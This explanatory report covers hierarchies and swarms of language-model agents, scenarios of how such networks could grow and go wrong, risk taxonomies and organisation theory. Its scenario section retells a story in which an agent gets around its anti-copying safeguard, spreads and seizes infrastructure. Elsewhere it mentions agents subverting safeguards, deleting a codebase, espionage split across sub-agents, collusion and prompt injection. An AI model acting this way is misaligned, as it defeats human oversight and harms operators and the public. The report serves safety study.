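# Large hierarchies of specialised language-model agents and the risks of their self-organisation

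## What a hierarchy of language-model agents is

A hierarchy of language-model agents is a group of AI programs in which some assign work to others, which may pass parts of it further down. Each agent runs on a large language model, a neural network that has been trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word and can follow written instructions. Developers build these hierarchies for jobs that one program would handle badly, much as a firm divides its work among departments. Chains of command can also form among agents without anyone planning them. Researchers study how these groups form, how their coordination fails, and whether anyone can predict their collective behaviour.

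*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that engineers had run teams of 1,000 agents by November 2026. Other teams had reached about 10,000. Most organisations were far from this scale. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected their agents deliberately, except in coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a task.

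### Agents

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Reid and colleagues break the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through one of its tools, and observes the outcome. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. The model only produces text, so software around it, called the harness, turns that text into a command, runs the command and feeds the output back to the model.

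An agent that repairs a faulty program might run the tests, read the error message, change a line of code and run the tests again, repeating this until they pass. A chatbot that answers a single question has no such loop, and neither does a pipeline whose steps a programmer has fixed in advance. Reid and colleagues use verbs such as "plan" as shorthand for outputs that would count as planning if a person had produced them. They do not mean that the model understands anything as a person would.

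A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time. For an agent, this includes its instructions, the record of its earlier actions and whatever its tools have returned. Each running copy of a model has its own context window, so a single model can run a thousand agents at once, each working from different text. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, claims that agents differ only in their context, the surrounding software and the underlying model.

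Much of the case for using several agents is that a model's answers can get worse as irrelevant text piles up in that window. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that must look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), few of them relevant to the fault. If a second agent reads the history, it can return only the 50 to 100 relevant tokens. Several agents can also explore more of a problem by working in parallel. However, using them takes more computation. Anthropic found that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and it recommends starting with one agent.

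### How one agent directs another

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or directs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the orchestrator starts a sub-agent by calling a tool, just as it would to run a search.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the orchestrator passes down only a written prompt. The sub-agent begins with a fresh context window, which holds that prompt, its own standing instructions and some background on the project, but none of the conversation so far. If the orchestrator leaves out a file path or an earlier decision, the sub-agent has to rediscover it or do without. The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. A sub-agent may read dozens of files, but only its final message reaches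 the orchestrator, which may shorten that message before answering the user.

A sub-agent can start sub-agents of its own, so "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents", as Anthropic puts it. The model chooses when to delegate and how many sub-agents to start. Developers can cap how deeply the agents nest, how many run at once and how much the whole run costs.

Agents can also affect one another through other channels. Reid and colleagues count as a link anything that lets one agent influence another, such as a direct message or a file that one agent writes and another later reads. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) adds the message bus, a relay where agents post notices by topic. In a security department, one agent might sort incoming alerts and post each under its type. The relay would then forward network alerts to an agent that investigates networks.

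The choice of channel affects what each agent can find out. Suppose one sub-agent checks a program for security holes while another assesses its overall architecture, and the first discovers a flaw in the login system that matters to the second. If both can communicate only with the orchestrator, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and forward the finding, and Anthropic reports that details often disappear after several such handoffs. With a shared database, the second agent can read the finding directly, but no agent controls the flow of work, and two agents may investigate the same problem.

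### Two meanings of "specialised"

Writers on groups of agents use "specialised" in two senses, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

A narrow agent can do only one kind of task because its underlying model or permissions limit it. Before language models, AI agents were generally narrow. Chess engines cannot drive cars and robot controllers cannot write code, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. The early scenarios of agent networks assumed narrow agents, so any broad ability belonged to the network as a whole.

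In role specialisation, copies of one general model do different jobs because their instructions, tools or context differ. In Claude Code, a short text file can be all that distinguishes a code reviewer from a debugger running on the same model. The code reviewer in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* consists of a name, a one-line description that helps the orchestrator choose it, a list of three tools for reading and searching files, the name of a model, and two sentences of instructions.

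Developers divide roles this way for practical reasons. An agent with more than 40 tools across customer records, marketing and messaging systems often confuses similar operations, so Anthropic recommends a separate agent for each system, with only the relevant tools. Different roles can also need conflicting instructions, such as to be patient in customer support but critical in code review.

Permissions make the two senses harder to separate. The code reviewer's model can write code, but the reviewer cannot change files because it has no tool for doing so. In that respect it is a narrow agent. A developer can lift this restriction by editing one line of the agent's file, whereas a similar edit would not enable a chess engine to drive a car.

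Most current evidence concerns copies of general models assigned to specialised roles, which matters for the older scenarios in two ways. One copy can often do another's job, so each agent may already have a worrying ability that need not emerge from combining them. Copies also share weaknesses. Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar contexts take very similar actions, so if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. Narrow agents built by different teams on different foundations might not fail together in this way.

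### Four arrangements

The simplest hierarchy is an orchestrator with sub-agents. Anthropic gives the example of reviewing a proposed change to a program. The orchestrator sends one sub-agent to look for security holes, another to check that the tests cover the change, a third to check the code's style and a fourth to judge whether the change fits the architecture. It then merges their reports into one review. The sub-agents don't need to communicate with each other.

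A multi-level tree repeats this pattern at each level. Suppose a company wants to translate a manual of ten chapters with ten sections each. The top agent gives each chapter to a different agent, and each chapter agent divides its sections among ten translators. The chapter agents therefore both receive and assign work. If they return only summaries, the top agent has to judge the translations from those summaries.

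In a group of peers with a shared forum, no member has authority over the others. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows one such group, the AI Village, which began with four agents. Its organisers gave the agents a common goal, a virtual computer each, and a group chat, email and shared documents for communicating. An agent in such a group takes on a task because of what it has read in the shared space, and any lasting division of labour has to develop from the agents' communication.

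A market connects agents with separate goals. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. No agent assigned work to another, and each responded to the prices its rivals posted.

Some groups of agents fall between a team and a market. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that serve different users but depend on a shared resource, such as a codebase, a computing budget or the money for a group food order.

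Only the orchestrator with sub-agents and the multi-level tree are hierarchies. This report also covers peer groups and markets because a hierarchy can form inside them and because they show how agents behave without one. Real systems often mix the forms. Anthropic describes a common hybrid in which an orchestrator runs the overall job while the agents on one closely connected part of it work from a shared store.

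### Span and depth

Two numbers describe the shape of a hierarchy. Span is the number of agents that one agent directs. Depth is the number of delegation steps between the top agent and the agents that do the work. The translation tree has 1 agent at the top, 10 chapter agents in the middle and 100 agents at the bottom, 111 in all. The top agent and each chapter agent have a span of 10, and the depth is 2.

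If every directing agent has the same span *s* and the tree has depth *d*, the total number of agents is

*N* = 1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*^*d*,

and *s*^*d* of them do the work at the bottom. One more level with a span of 10 would bring the total to 1,111, of which 1,000 would be workers.

The same 100 translators could also work directly under the top agent. The tree would then have 101 agents, a span of 100 and a depth of 1. This removes ten agents and a round of retelling, but the top agent must now write 100 prompts and read 100 reports. At 500 tokens a report, that puts 50,000 tokens in its context window, compared with 5,000 when ten chapter agents send it reports of the same length. A very small span makes the tree deep. With a span of 2, the company would need a depth of 7 to reach 100 translators, since six doublings yield only 64, and an instruction from the top might be reworded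 seven times.

Size alone therefore does not determine a hierarchy's shape. Martin's team of 1,000 had one lead and 999 helpers, which is a span of 999 and a depth of 1. Span can also exceed the number of agents working at once. For example, an orchestrator that can run only five sub-agents at a time can still direct ten, in two batches.

### Designed structure and self-organisation

A designed structure is one that people specify in advance, through prompts, permissions and the files that define each role. Self-organisation is the appearance of roles, rules or chains of command that no designer specified. Anthropic observed it among 45 agents with identical prompts, which told them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs and to review each other's findings. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. They built tools for themselves and came to specialise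 in particular kinds of flaw, though nobody had assigned them specialities. Agents can therefore divide labour without any of them taking command.

The related term "swarm" means many agents that work at once and can affect one another, with or without a hierarchy. Journalists began using the word after July 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents divided the tasks of an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, as CBS News reported in *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026).

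A designer can settle some features of a group and leave others open, which makes the group partly designed and partly self-organised. In another experiment, Anthropic named one agent chief executive in the prompt and told the rest to take assignments from it, but the chief executive had to work out which jobs existed and who should do them. In Claude Code, a developer can write the role of a reviewer, and the model determines during the run how many reviewers to start.

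Agents can also form links that the designer did not plan. Two sub-agents with no direct channel between them may edit the same file and react to each other's changes. Reid and colleagues found that agents working for different people in one organisation may interact in this way, through shared documents, calendars and code. An accurate chart of who assigns work to whom can therefore omit some of the influences on what the agents do. When examining an observed structure, it helps to distinguish the features the designers specified from those that arose during the run.

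Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but Reid and colleagues warn that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Collective misalignment is the term for harmful behaviour by a group whose members each behave acceptably when tested alone. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a related case in which a hacking group had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents, which carried them out. People planned that campaign, but it shows that checking each agent's task separately can miss the harm the tasks do together. Anderson argues that when nobody has planned the harm, tests of single agents might still bring out the same bad behaviour in an individual, but they cannot show how a larger swarm would develop or what it could do.

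## Scenarios of how networks of narrow agents could grow and go wrong

Before developers could run large groups of language-model agents, people explored the subject through scenarios, accounts of how events might unfold from stated assumptions. A scenario can show that a path is conceivable but not that it is likely, because the writer chooses the steps and can leave out whatever would interrupt them. Readers can later check each step against what happened, and for one influential scenario from 2019 they now have seven years of events to compare.

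### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that general ability would come from a large collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a text. He called this "comprehensive AI services". Many researchers who worried about advanced AI at that time instead pictured a single agent that would improve itself until it surpassed people at everything. In Drexler's proposal, some services would coordinate others, and some would build new ones. Because the collection could produce a service for any task that came up, it would be as general as the single agent even if none of its members were.

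The collection of AI services would grow by automating AI research. People develop AI through tasks such as choosing a training method or testing a system. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these too, and each improvement speeds up the next. AI could therefore advance quickly without any system rewriting itself, because one set of services would design and test another.

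Drexler expected this arrangement to be safer, partly because training a system for one task leaves out abilities the task does not need. For example, if developers penalise a translation system for using extra computing power, training should remove unrelated abilities such as planning a vehicle's route. The system may still know a great deal about the world, but making plans that extend beyond the current text would not help it translate.

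Separate services also give people more places to intervene. Developers can test each part, limit the information it receives and have one service criticise another's proposals. A client who distrusts one service can ask a competitor the same question. Drexler saw no reason why many services should automatically form one agent with one aim. There is no standard way to merge the aims of several agents.

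In the report, Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. People could also use the services to build a dangerous agent on purpose.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) describes a dilemma for Drexler's model, which Ngo had discussed with him. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are hard to divide between services. To write the critique, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it along the way, and it is unclear how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Systems that learn their own internal structure also tend to outperform those whose parts people have specified. Competition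 would then push developers towards unified agents.

Ngo also argued that a working collection would behave much like an agent anyway. Something has to choose and combine the services for each new task, and an overseer that can do this for any task needs broad knowledge and the ability to follow a plan for a long time. If it pursues a goal, it can use every service under it for that goal, however limited each one is. Companies would have reason to build such a system, because a chief executive who cannot improve on the AI's strategy only slows the business down. They might then give it an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value, a step that, according to Ngo, Drexler also considers dangerous. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer itself from bounded services. In that case they disagree mainly about whether such an overseer could compete.

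In a 2023 review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler acknowledged having expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. Developers adapt it to a role with further training or a prompt. Drexler still thought the abstract picture of many task-focused services matched reality, but now considered general agents easier to build than the original report had suggested.

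*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years after the report, uses invented costs to explain the change. If automating each task from scratch cost $1 trillion, a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion, and companies would work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If a general model instead cost $999 billion and each adaptation of it $1 billion, the same hundred tasks would cost about $1.1 trillion, so automation could spread much faster once the model existed. Only a few companies can afford to train the general model, so most agents would be adapted from a handful of models and might inherit the same faults.

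Drexler's account of how AI would be organised has held up fairly well. Orchestrators provide the coordinating service he described, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. His safety argument has held up less well, because it relied on each service lacking abilities outside its task, and a general model keeps its other abilities in every role.

### "Agentic Mess"

"Agentic Mess" is a story that participants in the eighth AI Safety Camp, a research programme, wrote in 2023. It describes how people might lose control of an agent after connecting it to a network of specialised ones. The writers offered it as an example of a possible failure, not a forecast, and listed several of its assumptions.

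The story begins with open-source agents, whose code anyone may copy and change. Enthusiasts give language models memory and tools, then publish templates that others adapt. Soon there are agents for personal finance, tutoring, accounting and much else, many of them running on medium-sized models further trained in one field. The story assumes that open-source agents become a major movement and that specialists beat general agents in their own fields. The first assumption has partly come true. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a 2026 position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, cites personal agents such as OpenClaw, which led to Moltbook, a social network where agents post with little human oversight. The second has mostly failed, since the most capable agents run on general models and are specialised through prompts.

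Next, the agents link up. Router agents pass each request to a suitable specialist, marketplaces give tasks to the cheapest bidder, and some agents take payment in cryptocurrency. Thousands of them work together much as people do in an organisation, though agents that shop for different users bid against each other for the same scarce goods and drive up the price. This step requires agents built by strangers to find one another and exchange work. The technical means now exist, and Hyland and colleagues name four protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) that help agents connect over the internet. However, Reid and colleagues found that companies still rarely connected their agents in mid-2026, so the scenario's dense network had not formed among them.

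In the story, this network becomes more efficient than the large closed models, and the alarmed AI companies race to build something more general. In reality, a few large companies kept the most capable models, and open models trailed them by some months.

A small group of developers then releases an agent that can modify itself. It keeps the same language model but changes its core loop, the script that determines which prompts go to the model and which tools the model may use. The developers set it to raise its average score on tests such as chess and mathematics problems. It improves slowly in a closed environment, but its scores jump when they connect it to the network, because it can now call on other agents and better models. The plot depends on such improvements continuing, and the writers admit that they were speculating about how far the process could go. The process remains untested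 in this form. AI does speed up AI research, but inside companies that direct and pay for the work.

The developers have included a routine to stop the agent from running copies of itself. The agent treats the resulting error as a fault in its own code and finds a way around it with help from an outside language model. Copies fill the server, and when a developer switches it off, test results keep arriving from copies elsewhere. The scenario rests on the assumption that an agent will treat a safety barrier as one more obstacle to its task, and this has been borne out. Hyland and colleagues cite demonstrations in which advanced models subverted safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, an example of irreversible harm that users had not anticipated. However, deleting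 files is far less than surviving on other people's servers while they search for the agent.

Programmers write detectors, but the copies that evade them survive and reproduce, much as antibiotic-resistant bacteria do. Each copy is only a script that depends on a language model, so the AI companies shut off access to theirs. Some agents respond by copying medium-sized models to other servers. They fight over computing power until online services fail, supply chains collapse and cities lose electricity. One agent offers to restore order, desperate people accept, and it ends up controlling most technical infrastructure. The experts in the story suspect that it is still trying to raise its test score.

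This ending can happen only if countermeasures fail almost everywhere, AI companies don't build something stronger first, and people hand over authority in a crisis. No event has tested that combination. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved many cooperating agents, but they belonged to one company and were not independent specialists from an open market.

In the story, one agent with an open-ended goal goes wrong, and the original network gives it abilities and places to spread. That agent resembles Ngo's overseer, which uses limited services for its own purpose. The original network never develops aims of its own, so the story is weak evidence about what a network might do without such an agent.

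### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis holds that this level of ability may first appear across a group of agents, none of which reaches it alone.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. An orchestrator asks one agent to search for market news and company filings. Another extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a third runs code to analyse trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no member can.

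Costs will probably drive the growth of networks of narrow agents. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses would pay for cheaper specialised agents and for orchestrators, the software that routes work among them. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later. If it becomes almost free, connections could multiply faster than people can build safeguards. A better orchestrator could also cause a sudden jump in the network's general ability by making better use of existing agents.

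People might not notice when this happened. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but an open network has no release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for lasting clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Such a network might include people, for instance if agents set the goals and hired humans to do physical work.

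The hypothesis that general ability will appear first in a network depends on single agents having large gaps in their abilities. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models at the time were limited to software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By late 2026, individual agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As each agent becomes more general, a network can add less, and the hypothesis becomes harder to defend.

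The financial example also fits the hypothesis better when the agents are strictly narrow, because copies of one general model would be pooling access to tools more than skill.

### Keeping dangerous abilities apart

Hyland and colleagues see the same division of labour as a way to make AI safer. They propose giving each agent only the abilities and permissions its part of the work requires, and combining such agents for larger tasks.

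They picture a system's abilities as a profile with separate levels for reasoning, knowledge, coding, planning and so on. For each ability, let *t* be the level that a task requires, *c* the level that the system has, and *u* the level at which unsafe behaviour becomes possible. The system should satisfy

*t* ≤ *c* < *u*

for every ability. A single model that serves all tasks must meet the highest requirement of any of them, so it is likely to exceed *u* on many simpler ones. Developers could instead assemble specialists for each task and stay within the limits.

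The same reasoning applies to permissions. Suppose an office assistant can read private files, open untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company. A malicious page could contain instructions to send the files to a stranger. Hyland and colleagues would divide these permissions so that no single agent holds all three.

Limiting a model's permissions is easier than limiting its abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that methods for avoiding hazardous abilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. One of them, machine unlearning, suppresses a model's abilities in a risky field but also sacrifices some useful ones. Hyland and colleagues accept that skills such as planning and persuasion can serve both good and harmful ends. They also leave open whether an agent short of one resource would compensate with another.

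The orchestrator poses a further difficulty. If it needs full information and unrestricted authority to coordinate the other agents, the designers have rebuilt the powerful single agent they wanted to avoid. Hyland and colleagues propose limiting the orchestrator too, or using several that check one another. Ngo expected a similar answer from Drexler, and the same question remains of whether the resulting system could compete with a general agent. Hyland and colleagues recommend single agents for work that depends on one unified context, and do not claim that a network would always be competitive.

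### Can a group do what no member can?

Dividing abilities among agents offers little protection if harmless abilities can combine into a dangerous one, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that they can. Suppose one agent can only read a company's private files and another can only send messages to outsiders. The two can leak the files together, though neither can alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, here reading, sending and leaking, and one rule that the first two together make the third possible.

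A safety check that covers only links between pairs of capabilities will miss this. If every rule had the form "*x* leads to *y*", any chain ending in *f* would start from a single capability, and the agent that held it could follow the whole chain alone. Testing agents separately would be enough. If a rule requires several capabilities together, separate tests don't guarantee that the group is safe. The theorem does not establish how often such combinations occur in real systems, or whether agents would find them.

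It also depends on the agents pooling their abilities. The files remain safe if the agent that reads them cannot pass their contents to the agent that sends messages. Dividing abilities therefore works only as well as the barriers between agents, and each barrier makes cooperation harder. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in an appendix. In their profile, they assume that harm requires too much of one ability, but several limited abilities may be enough together.

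The espionage campaign that Anderson describes exploited the sub-agents' ignorance of the whole plan, since they might have refused their tasks if they had seen it. A group can thus do things that no member would knowingly do, even when every member is able to do them.

Adding agents does not always make a network more capable. Hyland and colleagues warn that agents in a group may flatter one another, lose their distinct roles or fail to coordinate. The group can then perform worse than expected from its members' individual abilities.

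It is less certain whether a group can acquire goals of its own. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when it makes sense to treat a group as one agent. It describes the fear that several simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member. Reid and colleagues cite work by Riedl in which agents organised themselves into goal-directed groups with stable roles that nobody had assigned. Riedl had prompted those agents to consider what the others might do, so their coordination was not entirely spontaneous. An unplanned division of labour is also much weaker evidence that a group can acquire its own goals than the appearance of a harmful goal that no person or agent had supplied.

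### Two classifications of risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Such a classification can cover failures that no scenario has described. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together, as when two sub-agents make incompatible changes to a program. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like the shopping agents in "Agentic Mess". Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between sellers who should be competing on price.

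These distinctions help because a remedy for one failure can worsen another. Better communication may prevent miscoordination within a team, but it may also help rival sellers keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to such failures. Agents may have private information, or may be unable to make promises that others can trust. They may react to one another in feedback loops, and a small change in which agents are connected can alter the behaviour of the whole group. Competition can favour undesirable traits. Attackers gain new openings, and systems that are harmless on their own may develop new abilities or goals together. The factors can overlap, they note, and the list may be incomplete. When the list was published in February 2025, groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, and Hammond and colleagues called for new methods to find out how likely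 and severe the risks were.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) organises the risks by the size of the group. Among two to five agents, the meaning of a term can drift as they paraphrase one another, or one agent may obey an instruction buried in another's output and pass it on. In groups of dozens or hundreds, similar agents may agree too quickly on a wrong answer, and errors can build up as agents reuse one another's work. At the level of the whole system, the paper lists the three failures from Hammond and colleagues along with others, such as a split into opposing camps.

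The framework's central idea is the "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon", a boundary beyond which a group becomes unstable even though each model in it remains aligned, meaning that it behaves as its designers intend. Correcting individual agents then no longer restores order. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the boundary's position depends on who communicates with whom, how far people can follow the agents' reasoning, and how far the agents' goals have moved apart.

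The most useful addition is probably a set of quantities that experimenters could measure. These include the time an error takes to reach half the agents, the share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the records, and goal drift, which is the difference between the group's original objectives and its behaviour after a long period of interaction. Researchers could then use measurements to compare differently structured groups, rather than just calling one riskier.

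The horizon is still a conjecture. Bisconti and colleagues call the taxonomy conceptual and preliminary, and leave its validation to later experiments. They give no threshold for any of the measures and no formula for combining them, so an engineer could not tell which side of the horizon a system was on. A group might also deteriorate gradually, without any boundary. The taxonomy's definition covers only risks that tests of single models cannot reveal, but some entries fit it poorly. For example, the list includes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, which researchers can observe in one model.

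Later work has built on the idea, though no one has confirmed it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a follow-up by the same research group, uses the horizon to argue for governing the organisation of agents as well as training each one. Other parts of the two classifications have firmer support. As Tomašev and colleagues note, economists have shown that simple pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating, so collusion is possible with algorithms that already exist. Research on the wider risks that arise only from interaction is just beginning, according to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025).

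## What theories of organisation say about size, depth and error

Economists and management scholars studied why large organisations have layers of managers long before language models existed. Some of their answers are simple enough to work out for a team of 10,000 agents, though the results are only tendencies. Theory can show that a deep hierarchy should lose more of an instruction than a shallow one if nothing else differs, but not how much a particular team will lose. That depends on quantities that researchers have only begun to measure in language models.

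### Why large systems have levels

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) observed that systems as different as cells, books and governments consist of parts that have parts of their own. He called all of them hierarchies, whether or not one part gives orders to another. His argument therefore explains why a large group tends to contain smaller groups, but not why those groups have bosses.

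Simon's explanation begins with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time either of them adds a part, Tempus completes about 0.99^1000 of the watches he starts, or 4 in 100,000, while Hora completes 0.99^10 of his units, or 90%. Hora has to assemble 111 units for each watch, but Simon estimated that Tempus would still take about 4,000 times as long.

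Simon did not take the number literally. He concluded that complex systems form much faster when they can pass through stable intermediate stages, so most complex systems that exist are hierarchies. In a team of agents, a finished piece of work saved to a file can be such a stage. If the agent that wrote it crashes or fills its context window, another agent can continue from the file.

Simon also calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each part. Each part then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behaviour, so their internal details hardly affect it.

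Simon gives the example of a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach roughly the same temperature in hours, but differences between rooms take days to even out. Once the temperature within each room is even, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building. Departments in a firm work like the rooms, because most people communicate mainly with a few colleagues nearby.

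A sub-agent's summary serves the same purpose as the thermometer. An orchestrator can rely on it without seeing the files the sub-agent read, as long as little in those files matters to the other agents. In the earlier example, a login flaw mattered to two reviewers, so their jobs were less separable than the orchestrator assumed.

Near-decomposability is a property of the task, and dividing the task among agents does not create it. Simon noted that very few conceivable systems have it, although it is common in nature. Ngo objected to Drexler that nobody could easily split the writing of an essay between services, and such a task is not nearly decomposable. Simon left open the question of span, which is how many parts each level should have.

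### Hierarchies and markets compared

Once a group has divided its work, someone has to decide who does what. Malone (1986) compared four ways of doing this in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure*, using a car company as the running example, and published the comparison in a journal the following year as *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*.

In a product hierarchy, each line of cars has its own engineers, factories and sales staff. In a functional hierarchy, all lines share one engineering department and one manufacturing department, and the manager of each department assigns its tasks. In a decentralised market, the manager of each car line asks every outside supplier for a bid. In a centralised market, a broker who knows all the suppliers chooses one.

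Malone ranked the four structures by three kinds of cost. Production cost covers the capacity the group needs and the delay before tasks are done. Coordination cost covers the links between members and the messages they exchange to assign work. Vulnerability cost is the expected damage when a worker or manager fails.

| Structure | Production cost | Coordination cost | Vulnerability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
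| Product hierarchy | Highest | Lowest | Above a decentralised market; otherwise unclear |
| Functional hierarchy | Lower | Second lowest | Above both markets |
| Centralised market | Lower | Second highest | Above a decentralised market |
| Decentralised market | Lower | Highest | Lowest |

Product hierarchies have high production costs because a factory that makes only one line of cars may stand idle while another has a backlog. The other three structures avoid this waste by sharing workers across products. Decentralised markets survive failures best because a buyer can switch to another supplier and no central manager's failure can halt everything.

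However, decentralised markets need a lot of communication. Suppose 10 buyers deal with 100 suppliers of the same service. If every buyer contacts every supplier, the market has 1,000 links. Each task takes 202 messages: 100 requests, 100 bids, one to assign the work and one to report that it is done. With a broker between the buyers and suppliers, the market needs 110 links and 4 messages per task.

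The gap widens as the market grows. Malone gives this as one reason large firms replaced many small American businesses between about 1850 and 1910. Railways had enlarged the markets, and coordinating them without managers became too expensive. By the same logic, Malone predicted that computers would make coordination cheaper and bring back structures that need a lot of coordination. One manager might even make every decision in a large organisation, which is rare among people because the manager would be overwhelmed. Martin's team of one lead and 999 helpers is organised this way.

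Several of Malone's assumptions change when the workers are agents. A firm can start another copy of a model without recruiting anyone, so it can easily replace a failed worker. An idle agent also uses no computation. Sharing workers between branches therefore saves less, which weakens the main objection to giving each branch its own workers.

The ranking by vulnerability is harder to transfer to agents, because Malone assumed that workers fail independently, and copies of one model often fail together. A published reply, *Note—Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, broadened vulnerability to include opportunities that a group misses when its structure stops it from adjusting. Agents may be better at adjusting, since an orchestrator can rearrange its sub-agents during a job.

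Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues (2026), in *LAMAS*, apply a similar argument to language-model agents. Agents with separate goals have to negotiate before they can act coherently. Negotiation is feasible only in small groups, so larger groups need roles and rules that limit what each agent may do. Dellen and colleagues do not measure how large a group can be before negotiation stops being feasible.

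### Counting the channels

The usual argument for a hierarchy starts with the number of possible conversations. In a group of *n* agents, each can talk to *n* − 1 others. Since every link joins two agents, the number of links is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

For 10,000 agents this is 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000.

If 10,000 workers sit at the bottom of a tree with a span of 10, they need 1,000 supervisors, with 100 agents above those, then 10, then one at the top. The tree has 11,111 agents. Each of them except the top one has a single link upwards, so there are 11,110 links, about one for every 4,500 in the fully connected group. No agent has more than 11 links. Messages have further to travel, though, because one between workers in different main branches must climb four links and descend four more.

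People need time to build and maintain each working relationship. Software can connect two agents almost effortlessly, so the number of links matters less. The scarce resource is the context window. If each of 10,000 agents sent a 500-token report to all the others, every agent would receive about 5 million tokens, most of them irrelevant to its work. A supervisor that received reports only from its 10 subordinates would receive 5,000 tokens.

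A shared forum can also avoid the 50 million links, without a hierarchy. If all 10,000 agents link only to the forum, there are 10,000 links, slightly fewer than in the tree. But the agents still have to find the posts that concern them. A forum with good search or well-chosen topics might therefore do some of the work of middle managers, while one in which every agent reads everything has the same problem as the fully connected group. The channel count shows only that large groups need some way to limit who reads what.

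### Control loss

A tree with few links can still fail if instructions change on their way down. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this problem to explain why firms do not grow without limit. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out the argument at length. Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed a story or picture along a chain. In one experiment, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last version was recognisably a cat.

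Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. This covers both directions, since a superior with poor information gives poor orders. Let *a* be that fraction for one step of delegation. If it is the same at every step and nothing repairs the damage, the share that survives *d* steps is

*a*^*d*.

Control loss is the rest, 1 − *a*^*d*.

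Suppose again that a hierarchy has 10,000 workers. With a span of 10, the work passes through four steps, since 10⁴ = 10,000, and the tree needs 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 supervisors. With a span of 100, it passes through two steps, since 100² = 10,000, and the tree needs only 1 + 100 = 101 supervisors.

| | Span 10 | Span 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation steps | 4 | 2 |
| Supervisors | 1,111 | 101 |
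| Intention that survives if *a* = 0.95 | 81.5% | 90.3% |
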